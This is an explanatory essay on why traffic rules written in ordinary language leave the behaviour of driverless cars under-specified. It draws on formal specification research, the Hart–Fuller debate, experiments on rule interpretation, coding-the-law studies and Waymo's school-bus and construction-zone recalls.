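# Why rules in ordinary language, such as "obey the traffic code", under-specify the behaviour of autonomous systems

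## What does "obey the traffic code" leave open?

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions over time without a person approving each one. Anyone who builds or regulates such a machine has to state what it should do. Such a statement is a specification, whether it is made in words, logic, numbers or examples. The traffic code is an obvious specification that already exists for driverless cars. It is the set of written road rules in force in a place, including statutes, official guidance and signs.

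Legislators wrote the traffic code for people, who supply many details themselves. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) gives the example of driving from York to London. A person with that goal will "fill in" the details on the way, whereas building an autonomous system leaves them to the machine. The traffic code settles some of these details. It leaves others under-specified, meaning that several behaviours satisfy the written rules, including some that the legislators would reject.

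### From sensors to one exact path

A driverless car's automated driving system is the software and sensors that do the whole driving task. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) divides the traditional design into five stages. Sensing collects raw data from cameras and from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Perception identifies objects and lanes in the data. Prediction estimates what other road users will do next. Planning picks a trajectory, which is a path and the speed at each point along it. Control turns the trajectory into commands for the steering, brakes and motor. An "end-to-end" design replaces these stages with a single trained network. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design between the two. One large model takes in camera, lidar and radar data, predicts other road users' behaviour and generates trajectories,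 but it also outputs an explicit list of objects and road features that other software can check.

All these designs produce a very precise output. *AutoE2E* (2026) presents an open-source research model from the Autoware Foundation that outputs a single trajectory for each input. The trajectory consists of 64 pairs of values, each an acceleration and a curvature (how tightly the car turns), spaced a tenth of a second apart to cover the next 6.4 seconds. The developers intend the model to run ten times a second. Another planner, FrenetiX, computes a new trajectory at every control cycle even when the old one would still work, according to *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Planners update this often because a car at 50 km/h covers almost 14 metres in a second, and a cyclist can change direction in less time than that. A planner also cannot abstain, because the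 car keeps moving even without a new plan.

A traffic rule does a different job. In the simple model of motion that *AutoE2E* uses, the speed at each step is the previous speed plus a tenth of a second's acceleration, and it cannot fall below zero:

v(t) = max( v(t−1) + 0.1 × a(t), 0 )

A speed limit of 50 km/h rules out every sequence of accelerations that takes the car's speed above 13.9 metres per second at any step. It permits all the others, including the one in which the car never moves, and does not rank them.

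Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate validation layer that checks every trajectory the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and intervenes when one fails. The law is used there to filter trajectories, while the driving model generates them. Human driving lessons are just as coarse. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) points out that no instructor tells a learner to "drive 13.7 meters at the current speed and then accelerate". The instructor says "follow the car in front of you", and the learner works out the distances.

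### What counts as under-specified

The same problem occurs in software specifications that have nothing to do with traffic. Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, discuss software that automatically builds a controller from a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold always or eventually. Their example is an arbiter that shares one resource between two users. It must never grant both users access at once, and it must eventually answer every request. One controller that meets both requirements answers requests as they arrive and favours user 1 when both ask together. Another alternates between the users whether or not either has asked. If the arbiter controlled traffic lights at each end of a one-lane bridge, the same specification would permit lights that always favour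 the northern side when cars arrive at both ends together, and lights that keep alternating when no cars are waiting.

Under-specifying a controller is a harder mistake to catch than demanding too much of it. A designer quickly discovers excessive demands because the software reports that no controller exists. If the demands are too weak, the software still produces a working controller, without showing which parts of its behaviour the specification required and which parts the software filled in.

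Kress-Gazit and Torfah call a specification complete if nothing that satisfies it goes against the user's intent. They add that nobody can define completeness formally, since it depends on what the user wanted. A rule in ordinary language can also have more than one reasonable reading. Such a rule is under-specified if at least one of those readings allows a behaviour that the rule's author would not accept.

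Pooling the readings makes sense even when the author had only one in mind, because a manufacturer has to build to some reading and may choose a different one. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) warns that a system may conform to one interpretation of an imprecise requirement while the regulator holds another. A large P is not a fault in itself, since a rule can permit a thousand behaviours without harm if its author would accept every one. The wording is "would accept" because authors have often never considered a behaviour until a machine produces it.

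The extreme member of P is a car that never leaves the garage. It runs no red lights, exceeds no speed limit and cuts nobody off. German law forbids driving so slowly, without good reason, that you impede the flow of traffic, but a car in a garage isn't impeding traffic. Researchers who prove properties of vehicles regularly encounter this problem. One of the safety conditions in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) applies only when the robot's speed is not zero, so a robot that stands still satisfies it automatically. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification* (2018) notes that a policy under which no car moves would count as perfectly safe, and adds a progress requirement that after any moment there must be a later period in which all the cars are moving. The paper concedes that how much progress to require has to be settled by experience or simulation,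 not by formal derivation.

A car can satisfy the prohibitions in a traffic code and still be useless. Giving it a destination means it has to drive, but does not settle how much delay a little extra caution is worth. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a mathematical reading of the legal duty of care that was "useful" as well as faithful to the law, because an over-defensive car confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. That requirement is sensible, but they added it themselves.

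### Three ways to give way

One ordinary traffic rule is to give way to a pedestrian who is about to cross. A woman is standing at the kerb beside a crossing, facing the road, as a driverless car approaches. Here are three policies the car could follow.

- Stop 30 metres back and stay there until she has crossed.
- Slow to walking pace, creep towards the crossing, and stop only if she steps off the kerb.
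- Stop at the crossing and wait until the pavement is empty.

All three arguably comply. The car that stops 30 metres back leaves her plenty of room to cross, but she may not realise it has stopped for her, and the drivers behind it cannot see why it is waiting. The creeping car also leaves her free to cross, since at 5 km/h, braking at a moderate 3 metres per second squared, it stops within about a third of a metre once the brakes engage. But because it keeps rolling, she may well expect it to go first and stay where she is. Waiting for an empty pavement follows a cautious reading of "about to cross" that covers anybody who could step out, but on a shopping street the car might wait for hours.

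A legal definition of giving way is of limited help. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, cite the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty on which German road law builds. Under its definition, a driver who must give way to other vehicles may not continue if this might compel their drivers to change speed or direction abruptly. If the same definition were applied to the pedestrian, the creeping car would comply, because she was already standing still and does not have to change speed or direction abruptly.

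Most legislators would presumably reject the policy of waiting for an empty pavement, and many would reject the 30-metre stop. Whether they would accept creeping probably depends on the street. A drafter could require the car to stop between two and five metres from the crossing, which would rule out both the 30-metre stop and creeping. But the car could still wait for an empty pavement, and it would now have to stop even for someone who is waving it through.

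When the traffic code leaves a choice open, the car's behaviour depends on thresholds set by a programmer if its planner is hand-written, or on training if its planner is learned. Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end design after finding that "codifying human values was really difficult", as reported in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) argue in *Mind the Gaps* that learning spares engineers the work of writing down the intended behaviour, but they then have to demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches an intention nobody wrote down.

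### Five kinds of gap

The pedestrian rule fails mainly because of vague words, the most familiar kind of gap. The German code has many of them. Drivers must keep a "sufficient distance" from the vehicle ahead and may overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed. Courts have interpreted "substantially higher" as 10 km/h faster for trucks, and Esterle and colleagues used that figure for passenger cars because they had no other. In *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) ask, "how safe is safe?" Some words cause trouble even without an obvious scale behind them, because they have clear cases but no settled answer for some unforeseen ones. Legal philosophers call this property open texture. Other rules leave the decision to a person on the spot. Article 65 of China's traffic law requires drivers to obey the instructions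 of ferry staff, and *LawBreaker* (2022) sets this rule aside as too vague to express in its formal language for traffic laws.

A traffic code can also lack a needed exception. Suppose a van has broken down beside a solid centre line, which the code forbids crossing. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) describes what a human driver does: wait a while, check that the opposite lane is empty, and go round. A car that follows the letter of the rule stays behind the van. This is still under-specification, even though the rule forbids too much, because P includes waiting behind the van until a tow truck comes, which whoever wrote the rule would reject. Legislators do write exceptions when they foresee the need, but their lists tend to be incomplete. The German duty to keep right has separate exceptions for dense traffic, for built-up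 areas and for roads with three or more lanes in one direction.

Sometimes two rules conflict. On a German motorway, traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way over traffic that is joining it. But where a lane ends, drivers in the neighbouring lane must let the others in one by one, which is called a zip merge. Esterle and colleagues found that these rules contradict each other, because the code does not make the zip merge an exception to the right of way. Ranking the rules resolves some conflicts. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) reports a hand analysis of all 307 rules taken from the UK Highway Code, which revealed an implicit order. A police officer directing traffic overrides temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override the everyday rules. A rule with "must" has legal backing and so takes priority over a rule with "should". When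 two "should" rules conflict, the ranking does not decide between them, and the vehicle may follow either or neither.

Competent drivers follow unwritten practices that no traffic code contains. At a four-way stop, for example, they edge forward to signal that they are about to go. Manas and colleagues observe that a car that never does this might wait forever, since other drivers expect some assertiveness, but that creeping into the junction too early can itself be a violation.

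Finally, the code is silent on some questions, and custom offers little guidance either. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead with the lanes beside it still clear. The lane rules let the car drive past, but turning round is probably wiser. The code also leaves out many smaller matters, such as how firmly to brake for a light or how smoothly to take a bend, and Waymo uses a separate evaluation model to judge these alongside compliance with the law. Rules can also omit facts that seem too obvious to write down. In an example from *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (2022), engineers require a warehouse robot never to hit a wall. Unless they also state that walls don't move, the software that builds the controller must allow for walls that move and hit the robot, and it reports that no controller can comply.

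A single scene can contain several of these gaps. Adding an exception for the broken-down van that applies "when safe and necessary" still leaves the vague words "safe" and "necessary" to interpret.

### Telling a gap from other failures

Many driving errors by machines have causes that a better-drafted traffic code would not fix. Burton and colleagues describe how an image classifier might give an object an 83% chance of being a pedestrian in one video frame, then 26% for a person and 67% for a road sign in the next, though the two frames look the same to a human eye. If a car drives on for that reason, the fault is a perception failure, an error in detecting or classifying what is on the road. If the system detects a red light and plans to stop but the brakes do not respond, it has failed to execute a clear instruction.

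Engineers have related terms, but none refers specifically to gaps in traffic rules. The standard ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards from malfunctioning components. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish this from what they call nominal safety, which is whether the vehicle makes safe decisions when all its hardware and software work without error. Nominal safety includes gaps in rules, but it also includes a planner with bad logic that drives through red lights, even though the rule about red lights is clear. The "semantic gap" of Burton and colleagues, the difference between what designers intend and what they explicitly specify, is a closer match, but it covers the entire design of the system, not only the rules of the road.

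A simpler test is whether perfect sensing and perfect obedience would have settled what to do in a given decision. If not, the rule has a gap; otherwise, the fault lies in the machine.

"Obedience" here must mean following the text on some reasonable reading. If it meant doing what the author really wanted, the answer would always be yes and the test would detect nothing. Sensing covers only the present. Whether the woman at the kerb will step out is a prediction, which a system can get wrong without any fault in its cameras or in the law. To isolate the gap, we therefore also assume that the system predicts correctly that she will cross in two seconds if the car gives her room. It still has to choose between stopping 30 metres away and creeping forward.

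One event can involve both kinds of fault, so the test works best on one decision at a time. If the car mistakes the woman for a road sign and drives straight past her, that is a perception failure, because classifying her correctly as a pedestrian at a crossing would have ruled out driving past at full speed. If the car does classify her correctly, it has a clear view of a pedestrian at the kerb and a rule that it will follow to the letter, but all three policies are still available to it.

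## How differently do people read the same simple rule?

Programmers can interpret even a speed limit very differently. It looks like the easiest traffic rule to automate, because it contains no vague adjective and checking it means comparing two numbers. *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, presented by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti in 2013 and now a chapter of the book *Robot Law*, describes an experiment on this. Fifty-two programmers each wrote software to issue speeding tickets for the same recorded commute. The programs ranged from one that issued no tickets to one that issued a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit.

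### Fifty-two programs for one commute

The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They had two weeks and two sets of data, a car's speed from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius and a realistic set of speed limits that the researchers constructed by hand. One group had to implement "the letter of the law". Another received a spoken briefing and a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked. Students in the letter-of-the-law group were especially likely to find that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would.

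The programs differed because the students had to make choices that a speed limit does not settle. Perception failure cannot explain the spread, because every program received the car's speed and the limit as exact numbers. One choice was whether to allow a margin. US police officers usually overlook the first 5 to 10 mph over the limit, and a programmer could copy them or ticket every driver who exceeds it. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) describes this as a choice between the intent of the law and its letter.

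The students also had to decide what counts as one offence. An officer with a speed gun takes a single reading, but the Prius produced a steady stream of readings. A program could count each reading above the limit as an offence, or count a whole run of them as one. It could also make the penalty depend on how long the speeding lasted. On hilly roads, the car went over the limit even with its cruise control set exactly to the limit, according to Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*.

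These choices add up quickly. Suppose a car in a 50 km/h zone records twelve speeds, one per second: 49, 51, 52, 50, 51, 57, 58, 56, 52, 49, 51, 50.

| What earns a ticket | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above 50 | 8 |
| Each unbroken run of readings above 50 | 3 |
| Each unbroken run above 50, using only every second reading | 1 |
| Each unbroken run above 55 | 1 |
| Any reading above 60 | 0 |

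The third method starts from the first reading and ignores the two moments when the car dropped back to 50 or below mid-trip, so it counts three offences as one. Under the first method, taking ten readings a second would produce roughly ten times as many tickets for the same driving.

Only some of this disagreement matters to a driverless car. A car that never exceeds the limit need not know how many offences a minute of speeding amounts to, but the margin and the hills still matter. An automated driving system that must never exceed 50 km/h has to aim lower, perhaps for 47, and the speed limit does not settle how much lower. A designer who treats the limit as police do might aim for 55, which breaks the text but matches what officers tolerate. Red-light cameras have a similar margin, often a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds after the light changes, according to *Inefficiently Automated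 Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015). At 50 km/h a car covers almost three metres in 0.2 seconds.

Professional enforcers differ too. Researchers for NHTSA, the US road safety agency, surveyed speed-camera programmes across the country and found striking differences in how agencies ran them. Much of the variation came from state law and equipment, so the survey is weaker evidence than the West Point experiment, in which everyone had the same data. But 63 percent of respondents did not know that federal guidelines for such programmes existed.

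After the experiment, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own software. Robohub reports that all of them said no except one, who would agree if she could build in a secret exemption for herself. Shay and colleagues concluded that someone with rule-making authority should settle such details, and warned against leaving them to an outside contractor.

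### Core, penumbra and purpose

The speed limit caused trouble even though its central term is a number. Most rules also depend on ordinary words, and the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in *Verifiability* (1945) that more careful drafting can never make such words fully precise. He coined the term "open texture" to distinguish this problem from ordinary vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people hesitate over familiar piles of sand, and a definition that required a thousand grains would remove that doubt. People rarely hesitate over "cat", but Waismann imagined an animal that looks like a cat and then grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Nobody has decided whether "cat" covers such an animal, and a definition that dealt with both cases would still leave others that nobody has thought of. Similarly, the word "driver" in traffic codes was rarely a problem until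 there were driverless cars.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in a 1958 debate with Lon Fuller about the nature of rules, published in the *Harvard Law Review*. Their example was an imaginary rule that bans vehicles from a park. For Hart, the word "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning that includes an ordinary car, so anyone can apply the rule to a car without asking whether the result is good. The word also has a penumbra of doubtful cases, such as bicycles, roller skates and toy cars, which it does not settle and a judge must decide. A judge has the doubtful case in front of them, but a programmer usually has to choose before it has occurred.

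Fuller denied that a rule's wording alone settles even the core cases. Suppose some local patriots want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet Fuller thought the rule obviously does not forbid the memorial. If the rule exists to keep visitors safe, a moving car threatens that purpose but a truck on a pedestal does not. On this view, people rely on the rule's purpose even when they apply it to cars, but they think they are using the text alone because both give the same result.

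Fuller's second example was a ban on sleeping in a railway station. One man nods off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. Another has brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but is still awake when the police arrive. Read literally, the ban covers only the first man, because he was asleep, although it is presumably meant to stop what the second was doing.

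Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020) point out in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* that Fuller considered finding a rule's purpose a moral task, which involves asking what good end the rule should serve. He did not mean whatever purpose the legislators had in mind. His approach is therefore hard to build into a car, because a manufacturer would have to decide what a solid centre line is for before the car could judge whether crossing it to pass a broken-down van defeats that purpose.

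### Text against purpose in experiments

Hart and Fuller both relied on their own sense of what is obvious. Struchiner and colleagues tested how other people judge such cases in four studies. They recruited volunteers through social media, many of them lawyers or law students. In the first study, 272 people read about a restaurant owner who banned dogs to spare customers the nuisance after one had run around and barked. Each participant then judged four of eight incidents, reporting whether the customer broke the rule and rating from 1 to 7 whether the thing in question was a dog and whether it bothered anyone.

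| What the customer brought | Said the rule was broken | "Was a dog" (mean) | "Bothered customers" (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving dog | 96% | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Quiet dog | 90% | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| Guide dog | 48% | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Stuffed dog | 44% | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Robot dog | 27% | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Goldfish | 7% | 1.4 | 2.2 |

Text and purpose both predicted the verdicts, but text was the stronger predictor. Neither easily explains the verdicts on the guide dog. Participants rated it almost exactly like the quiet dog on both scales, yet about half of them excused it. They presumably supplied an exception for guide dogs that appears neither in the owner's rule nor in the reason for it. A machine given only the rule and its stated purpose would have no basis for treating the two dogs differently.

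The second study separated text from purpose by design. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer calls a rule overinclusive where it forbids something harmless, and underinclusive where it permits the very harm that it exists to prevent. With a "no shoes in the house" rule meant to keep the floor clean, brand-new shoes are a case of overinclusion and muddy bare feet are a case of underinclusion. Two hundred people judged cases under four such rules. The estimated probability that a participant would call the rule broken was:

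- 93% when the act violated both text and purpose
- 62% when it violated only the text
- 22% when it violated only the purpose
- 4% when it violated neither.

Legal training made little difference. Among participants who had it, the two middle figures were 58% and 25%. The results favour Hart's side, since people often said a rule was broken even when nobody was harmed. But they were far from unanimous, and more than a third would have let the new shoes in. Only the park rule did not fit the pattern, apparently because participants did not count the toy car in that scenario as a vehicle.

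Borderline cases divided people more. In the third study, 175 participants saw cases drawn from a set of 24. Some rated whether the rule was broken, others whether its text was violated, and others whether the person deserved blame. Ratings of whether the rule was broken correlated about equally with ratings of text violation (0.55) and blame (0.61). In one case, a driver dictated messages to a phone under a law against sending text messages while driving, and then caused a serious crash. Answers about whether the driver broke the rule varied widely and averaged 3.1 on a scale where 7 means "strongly agree". By contrast, everyone who rated a case about a 60 km/h speed limit answered 7. Only about ten people rated each case, so the average for any one case is rough. The agreement about the speed limit is still compatible with the West Point result, because people can agree that a driver was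 speeding and disagree about what an enforcement program should do with an hour of data.

Even the preference for text depended on how the researchers asked. In the fourth study, 364 people rated whether a person had broken a rule in clear cases of overinclusion and underinclusion, and some of them were also asked whether the person was morally to blame. Those who weren't asked about blame rated the two types of case about the same, with averages of 3.46 for overinclusion and 3.54 for underinclusion out of 7. Among those who were asked, the averages were 4.58 for overinclusion and 3.45 for underinclusion. People were more willing to say that the person had broken the rule when they could say separately that the person had done nothing wrong.

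Struchiner and colleagues offer two explanations and do not choose between them. The ordinary idea of a rule may contain both text and purpose, or it may contain only the text, with people saying "no violation" when they mean "no blame". The difference matters to anyone who wants a machine to follow rules as people understand them. If purpose is part of the rule, a car that crosses the solid line to pass the van may not have broken it, but if the rule is only its text, the car has broken it and the violation should be excused.

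Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, found that people can also see someone as culpable for defeating a law's purpose without technically breaking it. A manufacturer therefore cannot count on literal compliance to protect it from public anger after a crash. Using a language model to interpret the rules would not remove the disagreement either. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, found that small changes to a question's format could reverse a model's legal interpretation, and that the models matched human judgments at best moderately.

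### When lawyers join the programmers

The West Point students had no legal training. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, tested whether adding legal expertise would help. They used fifteen teams, nine of computer scientists only and six that paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. Each team had up to five hours to turn part of the US bankruptcy statute into a web tool that advises people on which debts bankruptcy will not cancel. The extract covered debts from fraud, debts for family support, and student loans, which a court can cancel only if repaying them would cause "undue hardship".

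Part of the task had one right answer. Courts consider each debt separately, so a person with two kinds of debt needs advice on both. Only two of the fifteen tools got this right, one from each type of team. Several computer scientists thought the statute let a fraudster escape repayment by taking out a student loan. One of them said this did not seem right, but took it to be what the text meant.

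The mixed teams mostly failed for a different reason. Their lawyers generally understood the law, but the outlines and flowcharts they gave the programmers left some cases unspecified. One outline, for example, did not show whether the program should stop or continue after a "yes". The programmers had to guess, and some then trusted the written outline over the lawyer's later spoken corrections. The members of the one mixed team that succeeded spent much longer explaining the law and the code to each other.

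"Undue hardship" has no single correct meaning, though US courts have developed two tests for it. Six of the nine computer science teams asked users whether they would suffer undue hardship. Two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left the exception out. All the lawyers recognised that the phrase was ambiguous, but five of the six mixed teams made it stricter than the courts do, because strict conditions were easier to code. Many replaced a "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although judges have cancelled the loans of people who live above it.

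Few of the programmers suspected a problem, and fifteen of the nineteen computer scientists were willing to let court clerks use their tool to decide real cases. None of the six law students were. The students worked in small teams for an afternoon, and Escher and colleagues caution against applying the results to well-funded companies with long schedules. Even if a car maker tested its software for years, testing would reveal a misreading only if somebody on the team knew the correct reading, and the study's programmers treated testing as a search for bugs in the code. Burdon (2024) likewise traces differences in coded law to the coders' mindsets, and distinguishes computational, legal and regulatory approaches to interpretation.

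Driving software could easily drift towards strictness too. A programmer who has to put a number on "sufficient distance" may find a large fixed gap easier to defend than a judgement about the circumstances. Strict thresholds deny relief to debtors in bankruptcy, while on a motorway they leave overlong gaps that encourage other drivers to cut in.

### Literal rules without discretion

Although purpose often matters to people, there may be good reasons to want a machine that follows the text alone. Struchiner and colleagues summarise Schauer's defence of literal reading. Schauer accepts that it sometimes gives a worse result than a wise decision about the individual case would, but he argues that looking for the best answer every time is worse overall, because it takes more time and resources and people make mistakes when they try. A judge who sticks to the text may therefore do better on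 average than one who weighs everything. Clear rules also let people with different values predict one another's behaviour. Even well-meaning drivers need a rule about which side of the road to use.

Much of this carries over to driverless cars. Pedestrians and other drivers benefit if they can predict what a car will do, which would be hard if it improvised around the law. The argument from error is also strong while a machine's judgement about purposes is poor, but it weakens as that judgement improves.

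The argument from predictability rests on the unstated assumption that readers will take the same instruction from the text. That assumption failed for the West Point programs. Each program would treat the same commute identically every time, but nobody could have predicted the number of tickets from the speed limit alone. To get the benefit Schauer describes, somebody must first publish the margin, the sampling rate and the definition of an offence, and drivers are then relying on a much longer rule than the one on the sign.

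Human enforcement also softens the bad results of reading rules literally. A police officer can ignore a small excess, a prosecutor can drop a case, and a judge can find a violation but impose no penalty. Hartzog and colleagues argue that legislators wrote many laws assuming this leniency would exist, so enforcing them perfectly changes what they require. They propose conserving human judgement, so a city that automates the detection of offences should deliberately keep people involved in deciding guilt or punishment.

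Officers who have the discretion to let drivers off can also use it to single drivers out. Participants at the conference where Shay and colleagues presented their experiment reasonably asked whether human error, bias and corruption were better than inflexible software. Strict automatic enforcement also changes behaviour. *Speeding into the Future* cites a 2016 study in Montgomery County, Maryland, which found drivers 62% less likely to exceed the limit by more than 10 mph on roads with speed cameras. Voters nonetheless rejected traffic cameras in 39 of 43 local referendums. This is only weak evidence that they wanted leniency, because many people object to the cameras as a way of raising money.

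With driverless cars, discretion is exercised earlier, when the car is programmed. *Ideal enforcement* discusses the possibility that every vehicle will be automated and programmed not to speed, which would eliminate speeding tickets or perhaps just displace them. Hartzog considers such perfect prevention even more troubling than perfect enforcement. If a human driver crosses a solid line to get round a broken-down van, an officer can overlook it and a court can excuse it. A car programmed never to cross the line would wait behind the van without committing an offence, so no official would get to decide that it should have gone round.

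## What happens when two instructions conflict on the road?

Driverless cars can leave a detailed official record when they move but should have stayed still, and almost none when they wait too long, for example behind a broken-down van. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to NHTSA and describe the remedy. Waymo filed at least five such recalls between December 2025 and November 2026, and the remedy was mostly new software. The filings give Waymo's own account of why its cars misbehaved. In two of them, Waymo attributes the problem at least partly to its system ranking one aim above a more important one.

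### The school bus recall

American school buses flash red lights and swing out a stop arm while children get on and off, and other drivers have to stop and wait. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came from a side street on the right of a bus that was letting children off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then steered round the front of the bus, close to the children, and drove away down the other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week by then, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

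In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars. It explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars to avoid impeding "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. Some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus calculated that they might be in its way and drove on to clear the road. They did this while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

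This courtesy towards buses was an older feature, but it caused trouble only after a software release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September. The release changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions, and with the new predictions it sometimes calculated that it was holding up a school bus. A simplified version of the logic shows how the fault could stay hidden until then.

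| Which instruction comes first | System concludes it is not in the way | System concludes it is in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid impeding the bus (before the remedy) | Car stays | Car drives on |
| Stay stopped for the bus (after the remedy) | Car stays | Car stays |

Both rankings produced the same behaviour unless the system determined that it was blocking a loading bus, so millions of miles of driving without that situation could not have revealed that Waymo had the ranking wrong. The August release did not change the ranking, but it put some cars in that situation.

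In October, Waymo's engineers traced the behaviour while analysing a rise in the rate at which cars passed school buses. The company installed a fix on every affected car between 5 and 17 November, and its Safety Board decided on a formal recall on 2 December. Waymo knew of 12 related citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. With the new software, a car no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus that is showing its signals.

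By the test from the first section, the traffic code had no gap here. Texas law requires a driver approaching a stopped bus that displays its stop signals to stop and remain stopped, as summarised in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The conflict was between two sensible instructions in Waymo's own specification, which ranked them wrongly for this case, so legislators could not have prevented it by drafting the traffic code better. Formal rulebooks, which list driving rules in an explicit order of priority, are one attempt to make such rankings visible before a car is on the road.

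Faulty prediction may also have contributed. A bus with its stop arm out is not about to leave, so a car beside it is usually not holding it up. A system that predicted this correctly would have stayed stopped under either ranking. But the car in Atlanta was near the bus's right front corner and may have been in its path. The recall filing dates the first known event to the same day as the Atlanta incident, though neither document identifies them as the same incident. Waymo does not state how often its cars were wrong about being in the way. Changing the ranking helps whether or not the car is in the way, because the car now stays stopped whatever it predicts about the bus.

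### Violations after the remedy

The school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses in November, after Waymo had said the software was updated. Waymo believed that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an NHTSA email to Waymo of 24 November, Topka (2025) asked whether the company would stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested after documenting 19 violations. Education Week (2026) reported 23 violations by late January, when the district was still making the same request.

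One of the later incidents had a very different cause from the one in the recall. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then went past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the company's remote assistance staff, who advise its cars, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed the bus while the car waited for an answer. A worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, followed by another vehicle, but nobody crashed.

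Human error is the most likely label for this incident, because the law was clear and the car stopped and asked for help but got the wrong answer. That label is provisional, since the NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published this account in March 2026, and the account does not describe what the worker could see. The wording of the question may also have contributed to the error. It combined whether the vehicle was a school bus with whether its signals were active, so a one-word "No" might have answered either.

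The car's design also ranked the remote worker's reply above whatever the car's own sensors had picked up, even with two stop arms in front of the car. Less than six weeks earlier, in a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had asked how the car or its remote staff decide that it may proceed despite a stopped school bus. The agency also asked whether Waymo thought its approach complied with every applicable law, and why.

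On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March. A car can pass a bus without anybody issuing a citation, so the lack of citations does not prove the fix worked. However, NHTSA has not found that the remedy failed.

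The dates alone do not show that changing the priority failed. Waymo's engineers had noticed cars passing buses at an increased rate, which suggests that some cars were already doing so before the August release, for other reasons. The update may have removed one cause and left the others in place. Austin's public count is little help in judging the update, since 19 of its 23 incidents were already on record a week afterwards. NHTSA presumably counted many incidents from later months or other cities, but Bot Mutiny notes that the agency keeps the total confidential.

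The incidents after the remedy, apart from the one on 12 January, therefore have to be classed as "unknown". A few could involve a gap in the law. In its December letter, NHTSA asked about cars passing a bus that was only preparing to load, for example when its stop arm had just begun to move. A rule about buses that display stop signals does not clearly cover that moment.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

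Waymo's other recall over priorities came in June 2026 and covered 3,871 cars that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the system wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The "and/or" doesn't separate problems with priorities, where a car recognises the cones but crosses them to avoid something else, from perception failures, where it doesn't recognise the zone. Waymo kept this wording when it amended the 17 June report on 2 July.

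The filing is more specific about six of the events. One car on 11 April and five more on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix into planned construction zones. Waymo states that the cars did not recognise the signs. These six are perception failures, because a ramp closure sign plainly means that cars must not enter.

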